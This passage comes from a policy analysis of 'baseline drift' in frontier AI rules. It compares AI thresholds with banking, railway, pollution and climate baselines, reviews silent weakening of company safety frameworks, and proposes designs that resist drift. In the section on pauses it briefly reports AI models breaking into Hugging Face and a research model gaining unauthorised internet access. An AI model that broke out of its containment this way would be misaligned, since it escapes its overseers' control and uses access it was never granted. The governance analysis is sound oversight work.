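| Every other bank halves | 392 | 2.0% | 200 | 1.0% |

If every bank doubles in size, the losses that governments might have to cover double too, but no bank's method 1 score rises. Method 1 also gives the same result whether a bank has grown or its rivals have shrunk. Method 1 may be right for deciding which banks matter most, but it is a poor guide to the total danger.

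Method 2 has the opposite problem. Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Targeted Recalibration with Strategic Implications* explains that regulators chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank could predict how its own decisions would change its surcharge. But growth and inflation make every bank's balance sheet larger in dollars. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, calculates that the economy has grown 91 percent in nominal terms since the end of 2012. If a bank had grown at the same rate, the part of its score that comes from fixed coefficients would have risen from 160 points to about 306.

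The Federal Reserve now proposes to divide the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth and inflation. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks*, 1.2 matches how far the two methods have diverged since late 2019. The surcharge depends heavily on the starting year. The Financial Services Forum estimates that the average American surcharge is 2.7 percent today and would be 2.3 percent under the proposal, or 1.7 percent with a full adjustment back to 2012. Method 1 alone would give 1.4 percent.

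Critics worry more about the yearly adjustment. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* estimates that the coefficients would have fallen by 39.4 percent by 2025 if regulators had tied them to economic growth since 2015, compared with about 17 percent from the one-time cut. The Federal Reserve had not finished the rule by the start of December 2026 but expected to soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). By then the gap between American and Basel surcharges was the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

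Even the relative system needs a fixed threshold to decide which banks report their data, and that threshold also drifts. According to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026), a change under discussion would raise it to €350 billion and could exempt 24 banks from reporting, or 60 percent of the reporting banks that are not globally important.

Europe's AI Act also pairs a comparison with a fixed number, and the two diverge over time, much as they do in banking. When they conflict, the American banking rule applies the stricter result, so a bank can't lower its surcharge just because its rivals have grown.

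Adjusting for growth makes more sense for banks than it would for AI. A country with twice the income can absorb a larger bank failure, so the same loss in dollars is less dangerous. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous because the AI frontier has advanced. Better vaccines or faster detection could reduce the danger, but frontier models' scores don't measure either. Banks' shares of the total also have to add up to 100 percent, so only a limited number of banks can be very important at once, while any number of models can be dangerous.

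### Railways and factories, where comparison tightens

The French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new rail system to pose no more overall risk than an equivalent existing system. A builder can accept more risk in one place if it removes at least as much elsewhere. The principle also appears in the European railway standard EN 50126.

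The principle compares the risk that remains after safeguards. A faster train does more damage in a crash, so its builder needs better signals, stronger brakes or fewer level crossings to keep the overall risk the same. Extra capability therefore has to come with extra protection. The AI clauses about competitors can have the opposite effect, since a rival's dangerous model may justify less protection.

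Whether such a rule becomes stricter depends on which existing system new ones are compared with. Suppose three rail systems cause 2, 4 and 6 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, and each new system is as dangerous as the rule allows.

| A new system may be | Highest rate allowed now | After ten new systems |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the safest existing one | 2 | 2 |
| No worse than some existing one | 6 | 6 |
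| Up to 10% worse than some existing one | 6.6 | 15.6 |

If someone then builds a system with a rate of 1, the first rule tightens to 1 for everyone who follows, and the other two don't change. The 510(k) route resembles the middle row on paper, but it can behave like the bottom row when tests miss small differences.

EU rules on railway risk assessment prevent part of this problem. Engineers may judge a change by comparing it with a reference system, but only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. A similar condition for medical devices would have kept recalled hip implants from serving as predicates.

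AI developers would struggle to meet that condition, because no frontier model has a long record of acceptable safety in the uses that worry regulators most. The railway rule also limits the rate of harm rather than the total, so if traffic doubles and the risk per kilometer stays the same, twice as many people die.

Pollution law goes further and bases the standard on the best performers. For toxic air pollutants, the US Clean Air Act requires existing plants in a large industry to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. In an industry with 50 existing plants, the best-performing 12 percent is six plants. If those six emit 2 kilograms of a pollutant per ton of product and the others emit 10, the others have to cut their emissions per ton by 80 percent.

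This works because regulators compare safeguards, and because a firm that invents a better filter can sell it to every plant that has to catch up. Regulators also turn the comparison into a numerical limit that inspectors can check at the chimney. Under the Clean Water Act, officials generally may not loosen such a limit when they renew a plant's permit.

The tightening isn't automatic, however, because someone has to redo the comparison. The Environmental Protection Agency left its national wastewater limits for steam power plants largely unchanged from 1982 to 2015. Companies can also agree not to improve. In 1969, American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI has few leading developers, which makes tacit agreement of this kind easier, whether or not anyone intends it.

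The best available technology may still leave a river too dirty, particularly if many plants discharge into it. The Clean Water Act therefore adds limits based on the quality of the water itself, and plants must do better than the technology standard if that is what it takes to meet them. The AI promises to follow "current best practices" resemble the technology standard, but most have no equivalent of the water-quality limits. It is also harder to measure how well AI safeguards work than how well a filter works, because attackers adapt to the safeguards.

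### Climate records with two baselines

Meteorologists use both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The World Meteorological Organization has countries calculate 30-year averages, called "normals", and update them every ten years. The current normals cover 1991 to 2020. The organization also keeps 1961 to 1990 as a fixed reference period for measuring long-term change. To measure global warming, scientists often use a baseline of 1850 to 1900, which approximates the climate before heavy industry.

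Copernicus, the EU's climate service, estimates that 2024 was 0.72°C warmer than the moving baseline, the average for 1991 to 2020, and 1.60°C warmer than the fixed baseline, the average for 1850 to 1900. The difference of 0.88°C is warming that already counts as normal under the moving baseline. When meteorologists adopt normals for 2001 to 2030, the first figure will almost certainly shrink, even though the temperature recorded for 2024 will be the same.

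A farmer choosing crops or a power company planning for winter needs a baseline from recent decades, because the climate of 1850 would mislead them. Measuring how much the climate has changed requires a fixed baseline. Similarly, a moving frontier can help an AI regulator decide which new models to examine first, while a fixed reference shows how much more dangerous models have become.

A fixed reference is harder to maintain in AI than in climate science. A degree meant the same thing in 1961 as in 2024, but AI tests keep changing, and linked scales such as Epoch AI's only partly correct for the changes. The climate record also has gaps. Few weather stations existed in 1850, so scientists publish the early averages with wider margins of error.

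A baseline also doesn't require anyone to act. Governments set limits separately in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Those limits refer to long-term averages, so a single year at 1.60°C did not breach them, and it triggered no automatic cut in emissions.

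## Have AI rules come to treat each new frontier as normal?

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and the evidence from this short period is mixed. Companies have weakened many of their written promises, sometimes just as a model approached a threshold. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their strongest models, and surveys do not show that the public has become less concerned.

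### Three routes to a new normal

A new frontier could come to seem normal in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

The comparison base can rise without anyone deciding to raise it, as it does when a rolling anchor is recalculated. A model with a given dangerous ability is then likely to get lighter treatment in later years, even though the rule's text hasn't changed.

Rule-makers can also rewrite a threshold as models approach it. If they do, revisions should cluster around the time a model reaches the threshold, and more of them should loosen it than tighten it.

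Finally, people can get used to what once alarmed them, as fisheries scientists did with shrinking stocks. If this happened with AI, concern would fall while capabilities rose, and companies would release the kinds of models they once withheld, even though they had not made them safer.

A looser rule can also be a better one, if people have learned that a danger was smaller than they feared or have found a way to control it. To tell learning from drift, we can ask whether the evidence about harm or safeguards changed, or only the comparator. Let h be the harm expected from an unprotected model and s the share of it that safeguards prevent. The remaining risk is

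h × (1 − s)

Suppose a company withholds a model with h = 100 and s = 50 percent because the remaining risk of 50 exceeds its limit of 10. It releases the model a year later.

| What changed during the year | Remaining risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards now prevent 95 percent of the harm | 5 | Learning |
| Better studies put h at 15 | 7.5 | Learning |
| Rivals released models with a remaining risk of 60 | 50 | Drift |

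Real cases are less tidy, partly because a rival's release can produce evidence. If a similar model has been in wide use for a year without serious misuse, the estimate of h should probably come down, though for rare catastrophes it should come down only slightly. If a class of models carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be an 86 percent chance (0.95³) of three years passing without one.

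### What companies changed without saying so

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic count of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks. Twelve developers had such frameworks, and Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could still be retrieved, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

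A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. In eight of the twelve pairs the company had published an account. The results for those eight were:

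| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

"Partly announced" means that the company named the general kind of commitment but did not say what happened to it. Companies were more likely to describe a change clearly when it strengthened a commitment than when it weakened one, but they were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely.

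Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of these made the frameworks stricter, the share would fall to about 48 percent. Zhu also counted changes that partly weakened and partly strengthened a commitment as weakenings. Without those mixed cases, the 75 percent falls to 70 percent.

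The counts depend on judgment, and no person other than Zhu checked the coding. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and for the reliability checks. In one sample, Zhu coded 58 percent of changes as not clearly announced, while two other Claude models coded 52 and 55 percent that way. The exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the finding seems fairly secure.

The study measures how the text changed, not why. A company can weaken a promise because it has learned something, and Zhu does not infer motives. Individual changes to thresholds say more about drift:

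- Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025, it replaced the dates and the multiple with "historical rates", while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".
- Meta's framework covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file with one that covered only models exceeding current capabilities, under the same version number and without an announcement.
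- xAI had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. In June 2026, it replaced this number with a general description of acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

DeepMind's change replaced a baseline fixed to a date with one that can move over time. Meta's edit excluded models that only match the best existing ones, so a company that caught up with a rival without passing it would no longer have to apply the framework. Neither company justified its change with new evidence about harm or safeguards, so both changes look like drift.

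Meta's 2026 framework loosens one rule in a more defensible way. Meta previously would not release a model at its "high" risk level. It may now do so if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even under attack. Meta listed this change in its changelog, and the new rule refers to safeguards rather than to other companies' models.

### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

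Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, more than any other company, so its thresholds are the easiest to track. The table uses the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the texts of the last two major versions.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can copy itself and survive without human help triggers more testing, no longer stronger safeguards | Looser |
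| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Tighter |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Automating entry-level research is no longer a threshold, but the opportunity for serious sabotage is | Mixed |
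| April 2026 | Doubling the pace means doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, at the higher reading |
| May 2026 | New weapons as harmful as COVID-19 now count, but only if the model replaces a rare specialist | Mixed |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown does not meet the research threshold | Clarified, at the higher reading |

The company also tightened its policy in some ways. It added two thresholds before any model had reached them, and its May 2026 change lowered the amount of damage that counts while raising the amount of help a model has to give. In both clarifications, however, the company chose the reading that is harder for a model to meet.

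The timing of the changes fits the second route better than their overall balance does. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard, eight days before first applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk of widespread misuse. That may be correct, but the company could have made this argument at any time, since it didn't depend on new evidence.

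The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold was then the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained that threshold. The remaining threshold required a model to compress two years of progress at 2018–2024 rates into a single year.

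In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked for another threshold between Opus 4.6 and the 100 percent speedup in progress that the policy now required. Opus 4.6 estimated that it would have sped up progress by about 9 percent. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add an earlier threshold, but it had not done so by July. By then it had removed the dates 2018 to 2024 from the remaining threshold's baseline, though the new baseline still leaves out periods of significant AI help.

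The February change has a reasonable defense. The threshold that Anthropic dropped required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic had already published such an analysis for Opus 4.6 without conceding that the model had crossed it. Much of that duty remains, because the new sabotage threshold requires similar reporting and applies when serious sabotage is merely plausible.

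Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in stages. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In October 2024, it changed this commitment for models that needed level 3 safeguards it could not yet provide, promising instead to reduce the risk promptly through interim measures. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its remaining unilateral promises to pause and explained the decision at length, mainly citing competitors.

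Cost may explain these changes better than familiarity does. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce level 3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but doubted it could do the same at higher levels. It kept the biological threshold whose safeguards it could afford, and rewrote the later thresholds before it had to meet their requirements. A company can do this without becoming less worried about the models.

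Anthropic also did not rewrite its research threshold again in November 2026, when it determined that the threshold was met. This is fairly weak evidence against the second route, because meeting the threshold did not require the company to slow down.

### What became of the line at GPT-4?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit.

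The letter used GPT-4 as a fixed reference point, so its meaning did not drift, but developers ignored it. No leading laboratory announced the pause, and Musk launched xAI the same year. In 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which was trained with roughly twenty times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

People came to treat GPT-4 differently. In 2023, the signatories saw it as the most powerful system anyone should train for the time being. Under its current policy, Anthropic treats the best models of 2023 as part of the ordinary background against which it judges new dangers. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for the EU starts the "most advanced" class at GPT-4o, a later and stronger model.

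Some of this change reflects learning about the risks. Active Site's laboratory trial found little evidence that even mid-2025 models helped novices complete the steps for building a virus, so a line at GPT-4 was probably too low for that danger. But this evidence arrived more than two years after the letter, when developers had gone far past GPT-4, and they never met the letter's condition. The companies' frameworks met part of the demand for safety protocols, but each company wrote its own and mostly judges its own compliance.

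The letter shows that a fixed line has no effect unless someone has the power and the will to enforce it. It is not evidence that rule-makers abandoned a rule, because nobody had adopted the letter as one.

### Withholding a model and releasing its successors

Developers have withheld models before. The computer scientist Bau (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, calling it too dangerous to release, and that he wondered whether this was meaningful. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By the test above, the release counts as learning, although other researchers had also begun to reproduce the model, so the baseline for comparison had changed too.

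Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because its abilities were much more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It withheld the model from the general public because attackers could have used the same skill. The company said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

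Later in 2026, it did release that class of model to the public, explaining that its safeguards had improved. The November versions of the public and restricted products use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2, the public version, has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 goes only to organizations that apply for it.

This arrangement is evidence against habituation, because Anthropic would have had no reason to keep restricting Mythos 5.2 if it had simply got used to these abilities. The company also stated its condition before the release, so it is less likely to have invented the explanation afterward.

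However, the baseline had also shifted. OpenAI had broadly released GPT-6 Astra in September and rated it at its highest danger level for cyberattacks. Anthropic may have released Fable because its safeguards were good enough, because a rival had already released something similar, or for both reasons. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic published how often attackers got past the safeguards and what rate it would have considered too high in April.

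No written threshold governed either decision. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its policy in a February revision, two months before it withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber risk. Zhu found that the same revision had dropped, without announcement, a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, but it could end that caution without changing the policy.

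### Stronger safeguards and three pauses

The best evidence against normalization is that companies have sometimes become stricter to their own disadvantage. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution and has kept improving them since.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It resumed work after changing its safeguards, as one would expect if it had learned from these incidents.

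OpenAI made both pauses in response to incidents it could hardly ignore. They show that the company still reacts to a visible failure, but they don't show whether it would notice a slow rise in risk without one.

Anthropic's pause was broader. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on risk could keep up. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also put off training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

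The stated reason for the pause passes the test because it doesn't depend on what rivals have released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the pause, Amodei (2026) ties the size of the risk to a developer's safeguards, training methods and willingness to hold a model back.

The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, and that it had been facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. Unlike a small company, Anthropic also already had a leading model on sale.

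Anthropic's line resembles the one in the 2023 letter. Both allow the best models already in use and rule out anything stronger. That meant GPT-4 in 2023 and the far more capable Fable 5.2 in November 2026. One practical reason to draw the line there is that stopping a release is much easier than withdrawing a product people depend on. But even a company that makes a serious pause can accept the current frontier as its starting point, unless it also asks whether the models already released are safe enough.

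### Has public concern fallen?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, then barely moved while models improved a great deal. If the public had simply become used to AI, the share answering "more concerned" should have fallen back toward 37 percent. People may still be partly used to it, because concern that kept pace with capability would have kept rising. The survey cannot settle this, since its question covers everything from jobs to chatbots, and people who already answer "more concerned" have no way to report that their concern has grown. The 2025 survey also came before the events of 2026.

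People who work on frontier models seem to have become more alarmed, at least in public. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to slow down the models their own companies were building.

Slow lawmaking can look like complacency. In June 2026, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If he is right, legislators leave old thresholds in place because they have not got around to changing them, not because they have stopped worrying. The EU's unchanged compute threshold fits this account.

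### Which route does the record support?

The evidence is strongest for the rewriting of thresholds, though it is still moderate. Several companies have loosened thresholds or removed the dates and numbers that gave them a fixed meaning, and Anthropic made some of these changes within days or weeks of a model approaching the limit. But the same companies also added thresholds, and cost and competition could have led to the changes even if no one had come to see the new models as normal.

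Some company frameworks, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's from 2025, are worded so that a model can stay below a threshold because other tools have caught up with it. No company has publicly said that it released a model for this reason when its framework would have blocked the same model a year earlier. Such a decision would be hard to see from outside, because the company would report only that the model had not reached the threshold.

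This difference in visibility biases the record. A company with a fixed threshold has to edit it to loosen it, and someone like Zhu can count that edit, whereas a company with a rolling anchor never needs to make one. Amazon has published only one version of its framework, so it contributes no weakened commitments to the study. Anthropic contributes more than a hundred, partly because it made more specific promises and kept publishing revisions. Readers therefore can't use a count of revisions to rank the companies by how much drift they allow.

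Habituation has the weakest support. Anthropic and OpenAI reacted strongly to new dangers in 2026, and the available surveys show no fall in concern. Still, three pauses at two companies within four months are too few to establish a habit of caution, and there have also been too few badly timed revisions to show that companies habitually move their thresholds. Nobody can observe what the same companies would have done if their rivals had been weaker, or if they could not rewrite their own thresholds.

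## How can a rule be protected against baseline drift?

A rule can drift because the models used for comparison get stronger or because someone rewrites its threshold. Rule-makers can guard against the first by adding a fixed reference point, and against the second by requiring a slow, public process to loosen the rule. Parts of both approaches already exist in laws and company policies, but few laws or policies combine them.

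### Two lines at once

A rule can combine a fixed capability line with a rolling one and impose duties on a model that crosses either. In the notation of the earlier 100-point example, it covers a model if

c ≥ T or c ≥ F(t) − d

so a model only has to reach the lower of the two lines. The example set T at 110 and d at 10, with a frontier that starts at 100 and rises 15 points a year. In year 1 the rolling line is at 105, and it covers a model scoring 107 that the fixed line would miss. In year 2 it is at 120. Every model above 120 is also above 110, so from then on the rolling line adds nothing.

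In the long run, a second line is useful only if it measures something different or triggers a different duty. The EU's AI Act has both a compute threshold and a definition based on capability, so a leading model can fall into the class even if its developer trained it with little compute. A rule could also require safeguards at the fixed line and new tests at the rolling one, since people understand the newest models least. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* supports partly redundant measures so that one can serve as a backup when another stops tracking capability.

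The main danger is that an amendment changes "or" to "and", so that the rule covers a model only if it reaches both lines. The higher line then decides coverage, which raises the threshold in year 4 from 110 to 150, and the rule drifts as fast as the frontier moves. California's legislators made a change of this kind when they replaced SB 1047's performance test with a cost requirement. They will face pressure to narrow coverage again, because a fixed line covers more models every year.

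### Keeping the old models

A rule can set a fixed baseline, such as "the best AI models of 2023", but that baseline is hard to apply once nobody can run those models. A regulator could require an archive of the reference models, the tests, the scoring code and the results of the human comparison groups. Evaluators would then run the old and new models side by side.

Comparing new models directly with the original model keeps errors from accumulating from year to year. If evaluators compare each year's models only with the previous year's, with a typical error of 2 points each time, the typical total error after nine years is about 6 points (2 × √9), assuming the errors are independent. If they rerun the original model instead, the error stays near 2 points.

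A threshold fixed to a dated reference model is also easier to test for than a position on a full capability scale. If the reference model answers half the questions correctly and a new model answers nearly all of them, the new model is over the threshold, even though the test can't show by how much.

An old model's score can rise after its release, however, because people learn to prompt it better and build better software around it. If the tools of 2026 add 8 points to the score of a model from 2023, a threshold at 100 moves to 108 without any change to the rule. The archive therefore has to include the tools available when the model was released. It also needs unpublished questions, since newer models may have seen the published ones in training. Having seen them would make a new model look stronger than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution.

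Losing the reference model is worse. If the regulator replaced it with the leading model from year 1, the threshold would rise to 115, and a model at 110 would no longer be covered.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use dated baselines, and SB 1047 briefly had one. Whoever keeps an archive of models also has to protect it, because some of them may still be worth stealing.

### No automatic exit

A rule can also keep a model covered until someone shows that it is safe. How well this works depends largely on what evidence the rule accepts. A developer might show that skilled testers cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, or that defenses now prevent the harm. Showing that rivals have overtaken the model would not be enough.

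The AI Act comes close to this, but it does not stop the European Commission from removing a model because the frontier has moved.

The drawback is that the list of covered models keeps growing. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rolling compute threshold would newly cover about 15 models a year, so after four years without exits the list would hold about 60. That seems manageable if the duties on old models are light, such as keeping existing safeguards running and reporting incidents. Continued coverage does much less for open-weight models, because a developer can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people run. It mainly keeps those models on record.

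Exit tests also reward a lack of effort, because a developer that barely tries to draw out a dangerous ability is more likely to conclude that the model doesn't have it. Outside testers should therefore run these tests, with enough time and access to try seriously.

### What the three designs catch

The table applies these designs to the same invented frontier. The third design combines the no-exit rule with the rolling line because the no-exit rule doesn't determine which models enter.

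| Model | Two lines (110, or within 10 of the frontier) | Dated anchor (100) | Rolling line, no automatic exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 110 points, released in year 1 | Years 1–4 | Years 1–4 | Years 1–4 |
| B: 107 points, released in year 1 | Year 1 only | Years 1–4 | Years 1–4 |
| C: 112 points, released in year 3 | Years 3–4 | Years 3–4 | Never |
| D: 103 points, released in year 3 | Never | Years 3–4 | Never |
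| Leader of year 4: 160 points | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |

Suppose the dangerous ability begins at 110 points. The two-line rule then covers every dangerous model, plus B for one year. The dated anchor also covers every dangerous model, but it permanently covers B and D too, because the frontier happened to be below 110 on the chosen date. If the frontier had been at 120 on that date, the anchor would have missed A and C, which are dangerous.

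The third design covers A but not C, even though C is stronger, only because C came later. This is a serious gap in an industry where training gets cheaper, since the first imitators of a dangerous model are likely to arrive after the leaders have moved on to stronger models. Ending automatic exit keeps covered models under the rule, but it does not bring in new models that would have been covered a few years earlier.

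Adding the no-exit rule to the two lines fixes this. A, B and C would all stay covered, but B's developer could get B released from coverage by showing that it lacks the ability.

### Reporting against two baselines

Companies can report a model's added risk against both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines that Alaga and Chen distinguish. Suppose a group trying to make a weapon had a 1 percent chance of success before modern AI, has a 4 percent chance with current tools, and would have a 4.5 percent chance with the new model. The company would report an increase of 0.5 points over current tools and 3.5 points over the pre-AI baseline. A comparison with current tools alone would omit the other 3 points.

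This also makes it possible to check companies against one another. If each release takes the world just before it as its current baseline, the increases should add up to the total:

R_now − R_pre-AI = the sum of the increases from each release + changes unrelated to AI

If eight companies each report half a point but outside researchers find that the total has risen by 7 points, the companies' reports account for only 4 of those points. Cheaper laboratory equipment might explain the other 3, or the companies may have underestimated their models.

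Publishing two numbers does not stop a release, though, and a company can put the smaller one in its summary. A rule has to specify which number counts for which decision. The older baseline suits decisions about whether a model is dangerous, and the current one helps show which releases change the situation most. Anthropic's conditions for using the marginal-risk argument already include part of this design.

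### A cap on total risk

Risk reports can inform a limit on total risk. None of the AI laws described so far has such a limit. The closest model is American water law, which limits pollution in a river as well as the discharge from each plant.

Suppose a government accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and five developers pose equal, independent risks. Each developer is then allowed a yearly risk of at most about 0.2 percent, since 1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵ is about 1 percent. If a sixth developer arrives, either everyone's share falls to about 0.17 percent or the newcomer gets no share. Equal shares favor small developers, shares based on past risk favor whoever has already taken the most, and an auction would favor the richest.

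The larger problem is that risk is hard to measure. One careful evaluator might put a developer's risk at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, and any share the government might assign would fall between those estimates. Companies cannot settle the disagreement themselves, because none of them can see its rivals' internal models. An agency with confidential access to all the models would have to estimate every developer's risk by the same method. It could count the upper end of each estimated range toward the cap, which would give developers a reason to pay for better evidence. It would also have to reserve part of the cap for foreign developers and for open-weight models that have already been released.

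The government also needs to decide in advance what to do if the total risk is already above the cap. A 5 percent cap doesn't determine how to divide up the risk when the total is already 8 percent. The government could forbid new releases, but existing models would still pose most of the danger, so it would also have to require stronger safeguards on them.

Given these uncertainties, a cap is probably not yet precise enough for deciding individual releases, but it could work as an alarm. The agency would publish a rough total each year, and if the total rose above the cap, the fixed lines would tighten for everyone.

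### Making a rule slow to loosen

The designs so far fail if a company or legislature can quietly edit them. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their changes left out about a third of those that weakened, removed or moved a commitment. A rule for changing rules would require whoever wrote the rule to publish every version, mark each change and give a reason. They should cite the new evidence about harm or safeguards that justifies the change. If the actual reason is competition or cost, the company should say so.

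Another protection would be to apply tighter rules immediately but looser ones only after 90 days, and never to a model already in training. Anthropic narrowed one requirement in its security standard eight days before applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. With a 90-day delay, the old wording would still have applied at launch, and the company would have had to meet it, postpone the release or admit an exception.

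Outside approval adds protection if the approver can refuse and does not depend on the company for money. Anthropic already requires its board and a separate trust to approve some risk reports. In public law, the approver can be a legislature. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can usually clarify a definition in a statute but not eliminate it, and that courts have fewer grounds for striking down a statute than an agency's rule. Legislators could therefore set minimum coverage in the statute and let the agency extend it.

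A rule with a review date also needs a default outcome in case officials miss the date. The EU's compute threshold shows how long a number can go unchanged when the law allows changes but sets no deadline for them. The default should probably be to keep existing coverage, since a missed deadline is poor evidence that a model has become safe.

Such procedures can also discourage companies from making clear promises, because a company that has to justify every edit may prefer a rule vague enough never to need editing. The "publicly available" tools in Amazon's rule change every year, but the wording stays the same, so there is no revision to approve. The procedure should therefore also cover changes in how a company interprets a threshold, including the baseline it used in its latest tests.

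### Covering companies instead of models

Much of the difficulty with coverage comes from trying to define which models a rule applies to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes covering large developers instead. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a law could count only spending on computing.

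Once a company is covered, regulators can look at everything it does, including how it handles old models and those it uses only internally. A developer that learns to train a powerful model with less compute stays covered as long as it still spends enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

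Company-wide coverage also avoids some difficult accounting. Regulators who count training compute have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute another model used to generate the training data. Two states with the same compute threshold could decide differently and cover different models. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers coverage, but not if coverage depends on spending.

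Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a rival government steal a new training method, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after the drug leaves the factory.

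A spending threshold can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, which might build on someone else's open weights or use methods that larger companies paid to discover. SB 53's $500 million revenue requirement has the same problem, and unlike a spending threshold, it would also miss a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The spending figure can also go out of date. A company that spends $300 million and doubles its budget each year would pass $1 billion within two years, whether or not its models were near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such thresholds to need updates, but fewer than compute thresholds, because companies change more slowly than models.

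They also mention a hybrid, in which a single model can trigger duties for its whole company. A law could use this alongside the spending test to cover a small laboratory once it builds a dangerous model.

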